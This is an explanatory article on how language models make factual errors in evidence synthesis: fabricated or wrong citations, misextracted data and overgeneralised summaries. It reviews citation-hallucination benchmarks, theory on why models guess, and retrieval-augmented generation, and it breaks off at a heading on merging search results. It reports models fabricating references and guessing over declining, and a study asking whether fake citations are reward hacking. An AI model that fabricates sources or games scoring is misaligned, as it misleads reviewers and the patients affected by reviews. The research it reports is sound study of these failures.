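# Retrieval, fine-tuning and prompt design as ways to make language models more factual in evidence synthesis

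## Evidence synthesis and the factual errors language models make in it

Evidence synthesis means finding, selecting, appraising and combining studies to answer a question. Its most formal product is the systematic review, which may include a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the studies' results, if the studies are similar enough. Much of the methodology for evidence synthesis in medicine comes from Cochrane, a not-for-profit network that began in 1993 and publishes reviews on health and social care. According to the *Introduction* to Cochrane's handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), the World Health Organization drew on dozens of Cochrane reviews for its work on malaria, breastfeeding and essential medicines, so a mistake in a review can affect how patients are treated.

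Cumpston and colleagues report that a full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its plan. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 195 reviews, in which a review took five experts and 67.3 weeks on average. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, are appealing because they could shorten this work. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) introduced a test called AgentSLR, in which models work through the stages of reviews on dangerous pathogens. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about 20 hours per pathogen to do work that the researchers estimated would take people 385 hours. The researchers also judged that none of the five models they tested was reliable enough to run unsupervised.

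### The stages of a systematic review

A review begins with a question, which medical reviewers usually break into population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For example, they might ask whether adults with heart failure who take drug X die less often than those who take a placebo. The reviewers then write a protocol, a plan that sets out the methods before the work starts, including the eligibility criteria, or rules for which studies count. McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) note in *Defining the criteria for including studies* that setting these criteria in advance is one feature that separates a systematic review from a narrative one. The purpose is to "minimize bias", as Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) write in *Starting a review*, since a reviewer who has already seen the results could shape the rules to fit them. If someone mistakenly writes "adults" in the protocol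 when the question concerned adults over 65, the team will apply the wrong rule from then on.

Reviewers next search databases such as PubMed, which indexes more than 35 million records, using Boolean queries (terms joined by AND, OR and NOT). If a query is too narrow, they never see some of the relevant studies. Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4, a model since replaced, to write queries for 100 published reviews of cancer treatments. On average, the queries found 7.3% of the studies that the reviews had included. For immunotherapy, they found 27 studies, while a baseline of manually chosen key terms found 958. The baseline itself found only 18.7% overall, and it was much simpler than the search a specialist librarian would build. The results therefore show how GPT-4's queries failed, but provide little evidence of how the model compares with an expert.

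Screening means deciding which records meet the criteria, first from titles and abstracts and then from full texts. In the AgentSLR evaluation, an average of 9,132 articles per pathogen entered the first step, 1,102 reached full-text screening and 395 reached data extraction. Wrongly excluding a study is worse than wrongly including one, because full-text screening will usually catch a study that should not have passed, but nobody looks again at a study that the screener rejected.

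In data extraction, reviewers copy defined items, such as sample sizes and effect estimates, from the remaining studies into a structured table. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) stress in *Collecting data* that the unit is the study, not the report. One trial may appear in several articles and a conference abstract, and a reviewer who takes these for separate trials counts the same patients twice. Cochrane requires at least two people to extract outcome data independently, but errors still get through. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) checked 201 reviews against their original sources; 83% of the reviews reported using two extractors. They could not reproduce the data for 17.0% of 10,386 trials, and 85.1% of the reviews contained at least one such error. A single error matters most when the outcome is rare. In a trial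 with 50 patients per group, two deaths on the drug and one in the control group give a relative risk (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other) of 2. If a reviewer misses one of the two deaths on the drug, the relative risk falls to 1, which means no difference between the groups.

Reviewers also appraise each study's risk of bias, meaning how far its design or conduct may have distorted the result. Cochrane's tool for randomised trials covers five domains: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. An error in this appraisal affects how much readers trust the numbers in the table, even though the numbers themselves stay the same. For example, if a model reports blinding that the investigators never described, readers may mistake a weak study for a strong one.

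Pooling turns the table into a single estimate. In the simplest method, each study *i*, with effect θᵢ and standard error SEᵢ, gets the weight wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ², and the pooled effect is Σwᵢθᵢ / Σwᵢ. More precise studies get more weight, so a mistake about precision can do as much harm as a mistake about the effect. In a trial with 100 patients per group, the standard error of each group's mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, so a reviewer who enters it as the standard deviation multiplies the trial's weight by 100. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a check of 42 Cochrane reviews by Jones and colleagues, who found errors in half of them and gave this confusion as an example.

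All the data-handling errors that Jones and colleagues found changed the summary results, but none affected a review's conclusions. Xu and colleagues, who looked only at adverse events, found more serious consequences. When they recalculated 288 meta-analyses with corrected data, the effect changed direction in 10 (3.5%) and gained or lost statistical significance in 19 (6.6%). Most extraction errors do not change a review's conclusions, but readers cannot tell from the published review which ones do.

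The last step is to write the conclusion, which has to state what the evidence shows, for which patients and with how much certainty. Leaving out the patients or the certainty can make a review misleading even when its data are correct.

### How a language model comes to write a reference

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of its training, it processes a vast body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, so as to predict each token from the ones before. What it has learned is a probability for every possible next token. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

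P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, a phase called post-training. The model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from its weights without being given a document.

In this loop, the model never consults a catalogue. It easily learns the fixed form of a reference (surnames and initials, title, journal, year, volume and page range) from the enormous number of examples in its training text. After a title about heart failure, for example, it can predict the name of a cardiology journal and then a likely year. But no pattern determines which authors and pages belong to which title, so the model either has retained them or fills in something probable. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) warn in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* that true and invented references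 come out equally fluent. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, for papers from a fixed span of recent years. Almost every reference had a date within the span, but few matched a paper on record.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that was plausible for a computer scientist but wrong. They explain such errors statistically. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appears exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the share that never appears. A model that fits the distribution of text well will give some probability to birthdays absent from its training text, but it cannot distinguish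 the true ones from the false. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong at the end of pretraining.

This account only partly applies to references. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper on the same bound, points out that writers tend to mention a publication more than once, and that pretraining gives a model no statistical reason to invent such facts. A model can still make errors where the bound does not require them. It may fail to retain a paper that its training text mentions three times, and many of the trials a specialised review needs are hardly ever cited.

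Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. These tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores, on average, 0.1 points more than "I don't know".

Some researchers also blame word-by-word generation. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a snowball effect, in which a wrong token becomes part of the text the model continues from, so one early mistake leads to others. In a reference, a wrong first author would make a wrong title more likely. Kalai and colleagues give word-by-word generation less importance, because their bound holds for any model fitted to the distribution of text, whatever order it writes in. The two explanations are compatible. The statistical one concerns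 whether an error occurs, and the snowball effect may help explain clusters of errors.

### Six kinds of error

In ordinary usage, "hallucination" covers all of this. The word is too broad for evidence synthesis, because a check that exposes one kind of error can be useless against another. For example, a hypothetical review contains the sentence "Drug X cut deaths by 20% (ref. 12)." We assume at first that the sentence is true and based on a trial with 5,000 patients per group, in which 500 died on placebo and 400 on the drug.

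A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist, though it may list authors, a journal and a year. Searching for the title usually exposes it. Models that write without retrieving sources often make this error. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, no more than half of the references from any of the four models matched a real paper.

A citation can refer to a real paper but get its details wrong. For example, the trial of drug X exists, but entry 12 gives the wrong year or the DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) of another article. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checking, has separate categories for a wrong venue, a wrong year and a false identifier. Models make these errors even when they can search the web. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash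 the title and author names for each of 931 real papers, switched web search on, and asked for formatted references. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Some errors were isolated, such as a wrong page number. In other cases the author, title and venue were all wrong because the model had substituted a different entry. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited older ones, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that models rely on memory even when they can search. Part of the drop occurred because search engines had not yet indexed many of the newest papers.

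Studies differ in how many wrong details they allow before counting a real citation as fabricated, so their fabrication rates are not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues compare each reference with the closest database record and give 0.60 for a matching title, 0.20 for the authors, 0.15 for the year and 0.05 for the venue, with partial credit for near matches. A reference that scores at least 0.85 counts as existing, one that scores below 0.60 counts as fabricated, and anything in between is unresolved. A reference whose only error is a year that is off by five scores 0.85 and passes, while one with entirely wrong authors but no other errors scores 0.80 and stays unresolved. *CiteAudit* counts a reference as hallucinated if any two fields contain errors.

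An unsupported claim is a statement that its cited source does not back. A fabricated citation leaves its claim unsupported, but the problem is harder to detect when the citation is real and correct in every detail. For example, a review might cite a trial for a claim about deaths when the trial measured only hospital admissions, and only someone who opens the paper will notice. Human authors make such errors too. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies and found that 16.9% of the claims that medical authors attribute to a source are inaccurate, with 8.0% of all claims seriously so. In one of the milder cases, an article mentioned "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A fair test of a language model should compare its error rate with these human rates rather than with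 zero.

A wrong extracted value arises earlier, in the table. Suppose the 400 deaths on drug X were deaths from heart disease only, and deaths from all causes came to 450. The cut in deaths from all causes was then 10%. Xu and colleagues describe a real case in which a meta-analysis recorded 482 patients with heart failure in one arm of a trial that had reported 68. The 482 were patients who had stopped treatment because of its toxicity. Language models are prone to the same confusion, since a paper may give one quantity several times, split by age, place or severity. On the extraction tasks in the AgentSLR evaluation, none of the five models, which included GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, averaged above 0.67 on F1, a score whose maximum is 1. Sharpton and colleagues point out that forcing the model to fill in a fixed form does not remove the danger, because an invented number can still fit the form.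 That number then enters the pooled estimate with no citation to mark it.

If a review omits an eligible study, a reader who checks the sentence about drug X against paper 12 will still find no error. If the omitted study were a second trial of the same size, with 500 deaths in each group, pooling the two trials on the usual logarithmic scale with the weights given earlier would show a reduction of about 10%. When gpt-oss-120b screened both abstracts and full texts in the AgentSLR evaluation, it kept 81% of the articles that the human experts had included.

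A summary can state a conclusion more broadly than the evidence supports. For example, if a trial enrolled only men over 65, "Drug X cut deaths by 20%" is too broad. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of overgeneralisation: dropping the quantity or group ("drug X reduces mortality"), changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into advice ("doctors should prescribe drug X"). DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while Claude models did so in at most 20%. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in expert-written summaries of the same medical articles.

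The researchers finished testing those ten models in March 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. They also counted a change of tense alone as broadening, although it will often mislead nobody. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a possible cause of the habit. In its survey, language models rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than laypeople or scientists did.

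### Measuring the errors

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of eligible studies that screening keeps. Specificity is the share of ineligible studies that it rejects. Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, of which 50 are eligible, and a model keeps 45 of those along with 95 others. Its sensitivity is 45/50, or 90%, and its specificity is 855/950, also 90%. Precision, the share of the kept records that are eligible, is only 45/140, or 32%, because ineligible records are so much more numerous to begin with. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in their harmonic mean:

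F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.32 × 0.90) / (0.32 + 0.90) ≈ 0.47

For data extraction, the same formula applies to table fields instead of records. F1 gives equal weight to missed studies and wrongly included ones, so it is a doubtful guide for screening, where reviewers can remove wrongly included studies later.

Citations have measures of their own. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement, and citation recall is the share of statements needing support that have it. Liu and colleagues, whose work Zhao and colleagues cite, used the pair to audit search engines that write answers. Here is a short answer about drug X with five claims, all of which need support:

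| Claim | Citations attached | Citations that support it | Claim has support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X cut deaths by 20% | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| It reduced hospital admissions | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Side effects were mild | 0 | 0 | No |
| The benefit was greater in women | 1 (fabricated) | 0 | No |
| The trial lasted two years | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| **Total** | **6** | **4** | **3 of 5** |

Citation precision is 4/6, or 67%, and citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. Without the fabricated citation, precision would rise to 4/5, or 80%, but recall would stay at 60% and the claim about women would be no better supported. An answer can also score 100% on both measures even if it leaves out half the eligible trials.

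### Four remedies

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for relevant passages and places them in the prompt before the model writes. Prompt design changes the instructions, for instance by telling the model to enter "not reported" where a paper gives no figure. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training on a chosen set of examples. A multi-agent pipeline divides steps such as searching, screening, extraction and checking among separate model calls, each with its own task or tools.

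## How often models invent references when they write from memory

To judge these remedies, we need to know how often a model fabricates references when it writes from memory. The first measurements were of models that have since been replaced. As Naser recounts in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Linardon and colleagues later asked GPT-4o for six reviews on mental disorders. *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors* (Petrova, 2025) reports that 35 of the 176 references did not exist, and that almost half of the other 141 contained an error such as a wrong DOI. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 29% on body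 dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature. It wrote each review only once, so the rates for single disorders are rough.

### Three larger tests

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 40 fields of computer science and found that 50.3% of the references extracted from their answers were invalid. Each prompt named a field and a representative paper and required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references. The researchers requested 375,440 references in total but extracted only 331,809, because some models did not keep to the required format. Their software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and counted a reference as invalid if it found no title that was at least 90% similar. DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest rate of invalid references (14.23%) and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B had the highest (94.93%). The rate was 21.84% for Claude Sonnet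 4, 50.92% for GPT-5 and 59.47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and confirmed 392 of them.

The researchers also repeated the requests with both online search and chain-of-thought prompting (asking for intermediate reasoning before the answer) switched on. The average rate rose slightly, from 52.65% to 54.78%. Nine models moved by less than one percentage point, while GPT-5 got worse by 16 points and Baidu's ERNIE improved by almost 8. Xu, Qiu and colleagues infer that models fabricate references because of a fundamental limitation in what they know about the literature. The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion, because some models may never have searched, and their results can't show whether searching helps. The researchers turned both features on through settings at OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers'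 models, and they acknowledge that these settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

Naser tested ten small and mid-sized models on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence, and collected 69,557 citations. GPT-5-mini had the lowest fabrication rate, 11.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest, 56.8%. When Naser asked for recent advances, the models fabricated 74.1% of their references, compared with 55.0% when he asked for the most important and influential papers, and all ten did worse on recent work.

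These two rates are hard to reconcile with the audit's overall fabrication rate of only 41.7%. That total probably also includes a third kind of request, in which the model had to choose five papers from a list in the prompt. The design implies about 606 such answers per model, or some 3,030 citations, and GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 citations altogether. Its 11.4% fabrication rate may therefore mostly reflect copying from a list. The rates of 55% and 74% are probably better averages for writing from memory.

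Naser also included a control condition with the same topics, in which the prompt told the models not to cite any papers. None of the 3,030 answers contained a citation. Naser concludes that fabrication is "induced, not intrinsic", but the result mainly shows that the models can follow that instruction. A neutral question, which neither requests nor forbids references, would have been a better test.

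The most recent test is also the most relevant to evidence synthesis. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 published biomedical passages and, in April and July 2026, asked 26 models to supply it without web search. The models fabricated the reference in 55.4% of 24,518 responses. The rate was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026, but part of the improvement may come from more recent training data. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Mistral's small Ministral 3B. The results do not cover models released after May 2026.

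References to real papers often contained errors. Topaz and colleagues called a reference verifiable if its title matched a real paper and at least one identifier led to that paper. Of these references, 97.1% had the correct journal and 95.8% the correct year, but only 51.7% had the correct author list. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the right first author and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nearly the same share of verifiable references (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus got every field right in 54.6% of its responses and Sonnet in 19.9%. Opus scored highest of all the models on this measure, and GPT-5.5 reached 48.1%.

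### Why the rates differ so much

All three tests included DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Topaz and colleagues report how many of these two models' references were verifiable, so the table gives the rest as an upper limit on how many were fabricated.

| | Xu, Qiu and colleagues | Naser | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 10, 20 or 30 references on a computing topic | At least 8 papers on a topic, or 5 from a list | One missing reference in a biomedical passage |
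| Test of whether a paper is real | Title at least 90% similar | Combined score of at least 80 out of 100 for title, authors and year | Title at least 90% similar, then a check by hand |
| Option to decline | Forbidden in the prompt | Limited, since the prompt set a minimum number | Open, though only two models used it often |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | At most 54.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | At most 63.5% |

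DeepSeek is ahead of Llama by 32 points in one test and by 5 in another, so we cannot assume that a model invents references at the same rate for different kinds of request.

How often a model invents references depends partly on the request. A model asked to name ten papers on a broad topic can choose the ones it has retained best, whereas Topaz and colleagues set the harder task of filling one gap in a passage. Of the 69 references they removed, 50 were themselves published fabrications, so some passages may have had no right answer. A model may need no memory at all if it can choose from a supplied list. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) showed models a list of papers and let them cite about ten. Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst performer in Naser's audit, cited something that was not on the list only 0.36% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini did so 1.12% of the time.

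**Familiarity.** The models in Naser's audit fabricated 26.6% of their citations in artificial intelligence, 39.4% in biomedicine and 50.1% in structural engineering, where much of the literature is behind paywalls. In the GhostCite test, the rate ranged from 28.8% for computational linguistics to 80.2% for digital libraries. Even for DeepSeek, the best model overall, it ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in miscellaneous computer science. The date mattered even more. The share of invalid references was 27.6% among those the models dated to 2000 and 98.8% among those they dated to 2025. Most of the 13 models were trained too early for their data to include many papers from 2025.

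Familiarity also affects which real papers a model names. Naser found that the real papers that models named had a median of between about 360 and 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the medians for their fields were between 50 and 100. A reference list written from memory could therefore contain no fabrications and still leave out most of the rarely cited trials that a systematic review needs.

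The measured rate of invented references depends on how a study defines a match. Xu, Qiu and colleagues compare only titles, so they would count a reference as valid if it had the exact title of a real paper but the wrong authors and year. Naser gives up to 60 points for the title and up to 20 each for the authors and year, with a threshold of 80, so the same reference would score 60 and count as fabricated. When Naser lowered the threshold to 65, the fabrication rate fell from 56.8% to 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 33.5% to 11.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 28.9% to 14.0% for DeepSeek, leaving Llama with a lower rate than DeepSeek. The lower threshold probably better reflects whether the papers exist, because when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it found 71 to be genuine.

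Xu, Qiu and colleagues told the models to provide exactly the number of references requested and never to return an empty list. They also asked for "realistic and credible references", which a model could satisfy with a convincing invention. Their rates of invented references therefore describe models that had no option to decline. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, saying that it could not supply reliable details, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time. Every other model declined less than 3% of the time.

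For every 100 requests in that test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about 52 and fabricated about 10 of the 48 references it gave (21.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated 13.0% of its references. A reviewer who wants the fewest fabrications would prefer Opus, but one who has to check every reference anyway would get more real papers from Sonnet. Reports of fabrication rates need to include the share of requests refused, because a model could reach 0% by refusing everything.

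### The statistical account of guessing

Most models could have declined to answer but did not. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to pretraining and partly to how developers score models afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues link writing to a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors. In this task, half the statements are valid and half are errors, and a statement is classed as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate in this task. If a model cannot tell the journal that published a trial from a plausible wrong one, it will sometimes write the wrong one.

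The bound for facts that follow no pattern depends on the singleton rate *s*, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. Suppose a tiny training text contains ten statements about where trials appeared: four about trial A, three about trial B, and one each about trials C, D and E. The singleton rate is 3/10. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, there is then a chance of about 30% that the next statement would concern a trial the text has not mentioned so far. The model can only guess at such a trial's journal. The full result for *N* training examples is

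error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from the real frequencies. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays, *E* is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ. For the ten statements about trials, the third term is far larger than 1 and the bound is useless, so that example only illustrates the idea.

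The term δ matters because a model can avoid errors if its δ is large. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it imitates its training text very poorly, so its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Pretraining tends to make a model well calibrated, which leads to errors, but post-training could undo this.

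The second part of the account is that post-training often fails to do so because right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. Suppose a benchmark asks for 100 references, and a model can give 60 correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40. It scores 60 points if it leaves those 40 blank. If it guesses, its expected score rises to 64, because the 36 references it can expect to get wrong lose no points. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way.

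They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in a benchmark's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, the penalty is one point, so the model that guesses has an expected score of 64 − 36 = 28 points, while the one that declines still gets 60.

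### Objections and a direct test

The singleton rate does not account for errors about facts that the training text repeats. Two papers from 2026 attribute some of these errors to limited memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model with perfect data and optimal training but too little capacity to store every fact. They prove that such a model uses its memory most efficiently by giving some false statements high confidence, rather than by forgetting facts or declining to answer. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) presents a related bound, in which facts that the model encountered become unreliable because it cannot store them all precisely. Both results concern idealised facts with no pattern. They are compatible with the argument of Kalai and colleagues, which gives only a lower bound on errors, but they imply that repeating a fact in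 the training text may not be enough for a model to recall it reliably.

A second difficulty is that the bound is an average over questions with the same mix of common and rare topics as the training text. Reviewers ask about obscure trials far more often than ordinary writers do, so the error rate on their questions could be well above the bound, as the differences between familiar and unfamiliar fields suggest.

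The claim about incentives needs experimental evidence, because the work of Kalai and colleagues is "entirely theoretical", as their co-author Santosh Vempala put it in a talk. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026) reports an experimental test. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself, for instance by producing text that looks well sourced. Naboulsi put 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some with only pretraining (base models) and others at later stages of post-training. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation.

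The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Changing only the prompt gave the clearest result. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the base models. Asking for a longer answer without citations did not have the same effect, so length alone cannot explain the rise. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without labels showing which ones were real. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

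These findings fit the idea that training rewards text for looking scholarly, but a simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to do what the user asks. A model that follows a request for sources will produce more references of every kind, including false ones. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not. Naboulsi describes reward hacking as "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and comparing the resulting models. The models tested were also fairly small, with 8 to 72 billion weights.

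People also disagree about whether developers would want models that decline more often. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports that Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield expects users to abandon a chatbot that admits ignorance even 30% of the time. Xing also points out that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation. The release of Claude Opus 4.8, which declined more than half of the requests for a missing reference, is some evidence against the first point. People who need references for a review may also be more willing than the average user to accept "I don't know".

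Kalai and colleagues add that retrieval reduces hallucinations but does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds no clear answer, right-or-wrong scoring still favours guessing over admitting that the source is missing.

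## How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model passages to work from, so it does not have to supply every fact and reference from its weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. The researchers split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and connected a search component to BART, a small language model that wrote the answers. Human evaluators then compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written by BART alone and the other by BART with retrieval. They judged the clue written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of the pairs and the clue written without it more factual in 7.1%.

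Even with retrieval, the model still used what it had learned in training. On one set of questions, when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. This is a hazard in a systematic review, because a claim the model produces from training has no source, and readers may assume that the nearest citation supports it.

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, write the whole process as one formula:

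y, **C** = G(x, R(x, **D**))

Here x is the question and **D** is the datastore, the collection of passages that the program can search. The retriever, R, takes x and **D** and returns a set of passages. The generator, G, is a language model that takes x and those passages and produces y, the written answer, and **C**, a list of citations to those passages. A paper that is missing from **D**, or that R ranks too low, cannot appear in **C**, however good the language model is.

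OpenScholar is a system that answers questions about the scientific literature. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, built it and described it in a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in February 2026. They made the code, model and data public, so anyone can inspect each step of its pipeline.

### Collecting and splitting the documents

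OpenScholar's datastore holds 45 million open-access papers that appeared up to October 2024, though the researchers tested it with an earlier version that ended at January 2023. They had first tried giving a model Google's search results. Lead author Akari Asai recalls in the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) that this model might cite only one paper, or "pull from a blog post randomly". When OpenScholar finds a paywalled paper through a web search, it gets only the abstract, which may leave out the adverse events or the subgroup that a reviewer needs for evidence synthesis.

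A program then splits each paper into passages, often called chunks. OpenScholar cuts the text every 250 words and attaches the paper's title to each piece, which gives 234 million passages. The title helps because a passage that begins "Mortality was 8% in the treated group" may never name the drug. But a cut can still separate a number from its explanation. In the earlier drug X example, one passage might report 400 deaths, while the next explains that this figure includes only deaths from heart disease. A model that receives only the first passage could easily report 400 deaths from all causes.

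Longer passages keep more context but bring in irrelevant text, while shorter ones are easier to find but may not make sense alone. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes two ways to reduce this trade-off. Neighbouring passages can overlap, or the program can search short passages and then give the model a longer one that contains the match. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found that overlap made the index more expensive and brought no measurable benefit. But her test used general-knowledge questions, many of which have short answers that fit in one sentence. A trial's result and the definition of its outcome may be paragraphs apart, too far for a small overlap to put both in the same passage.

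Before running any search, developers can check whether splitting the documents into passages has damaged the text. No later step can recover an answer lost in the splitting. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recorded whether the known correct answer survived at each passage length.

### Vector search and keyword search

To search by meaning, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and does the same with the question. Its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector **q** and the passage's vector **p**:

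cos(**q**, **p**) = (**q** · **p**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖) = Σqᵢpᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σpᵢ²)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the question "Does drug X prevent deaths from heart failure?" has the vector (3, 4). Passage A, on survival in patients with cardiac insufficiency, has (4, 3), and passage B, on how to manufacture drug X, has (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5, so

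cos(**q**, A) = (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96

cos(**q**, B) = (3×5 + 4×0) / (5×5) = 15/25 = 0.60

The program ranks A above B, although B contains the drug name used in the question and A may share hardly any words with the question. Doubling A's vector to (8, 6) would leave its score at 0.96, because the cosine depends on direction, not length.

OpenScholar's retriever embeds questions and passages separately, a design called a bi-encoder, so it can embed all 234 million passages in advance. When a question arrives, it only has to embed the question and find the 100 nearest passages. Asai and colleagues started from an existing retriever and trained it further on scientific text, because general-purpose retrievers often do badly in fields unlike those in their training data.

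Keyword search is older than vector search and needs no training. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage higher the more of the question's words it contains, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and adjusts for passage length. *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021) explains that BM25 relies on overlap between words, whereas vectors can match texts that say similar things in different words. BM25 can therefore miss a paper on "myocardial infarction" when the question uses "heart attack". It works well for exact strings, such as a drug's code name or a trial's registration number.

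Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) found in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* that, on sets of general questions, the top 20 passages from vector search included the answer 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the top 20 from BM25. Later work favoured combining vector and keyword search, but the gain from adding vectors can be small. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) cites a comparison on nDCG@10, a score with a maximum of 1 that is higher when relevant results appear nearer the top of the first ten. BM25 averaged 0.429, a trained form of keyword search 0.477, and the trained form combined with vectors 0.485, so most of the improvement came from training the keyword search.

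### Merging the results

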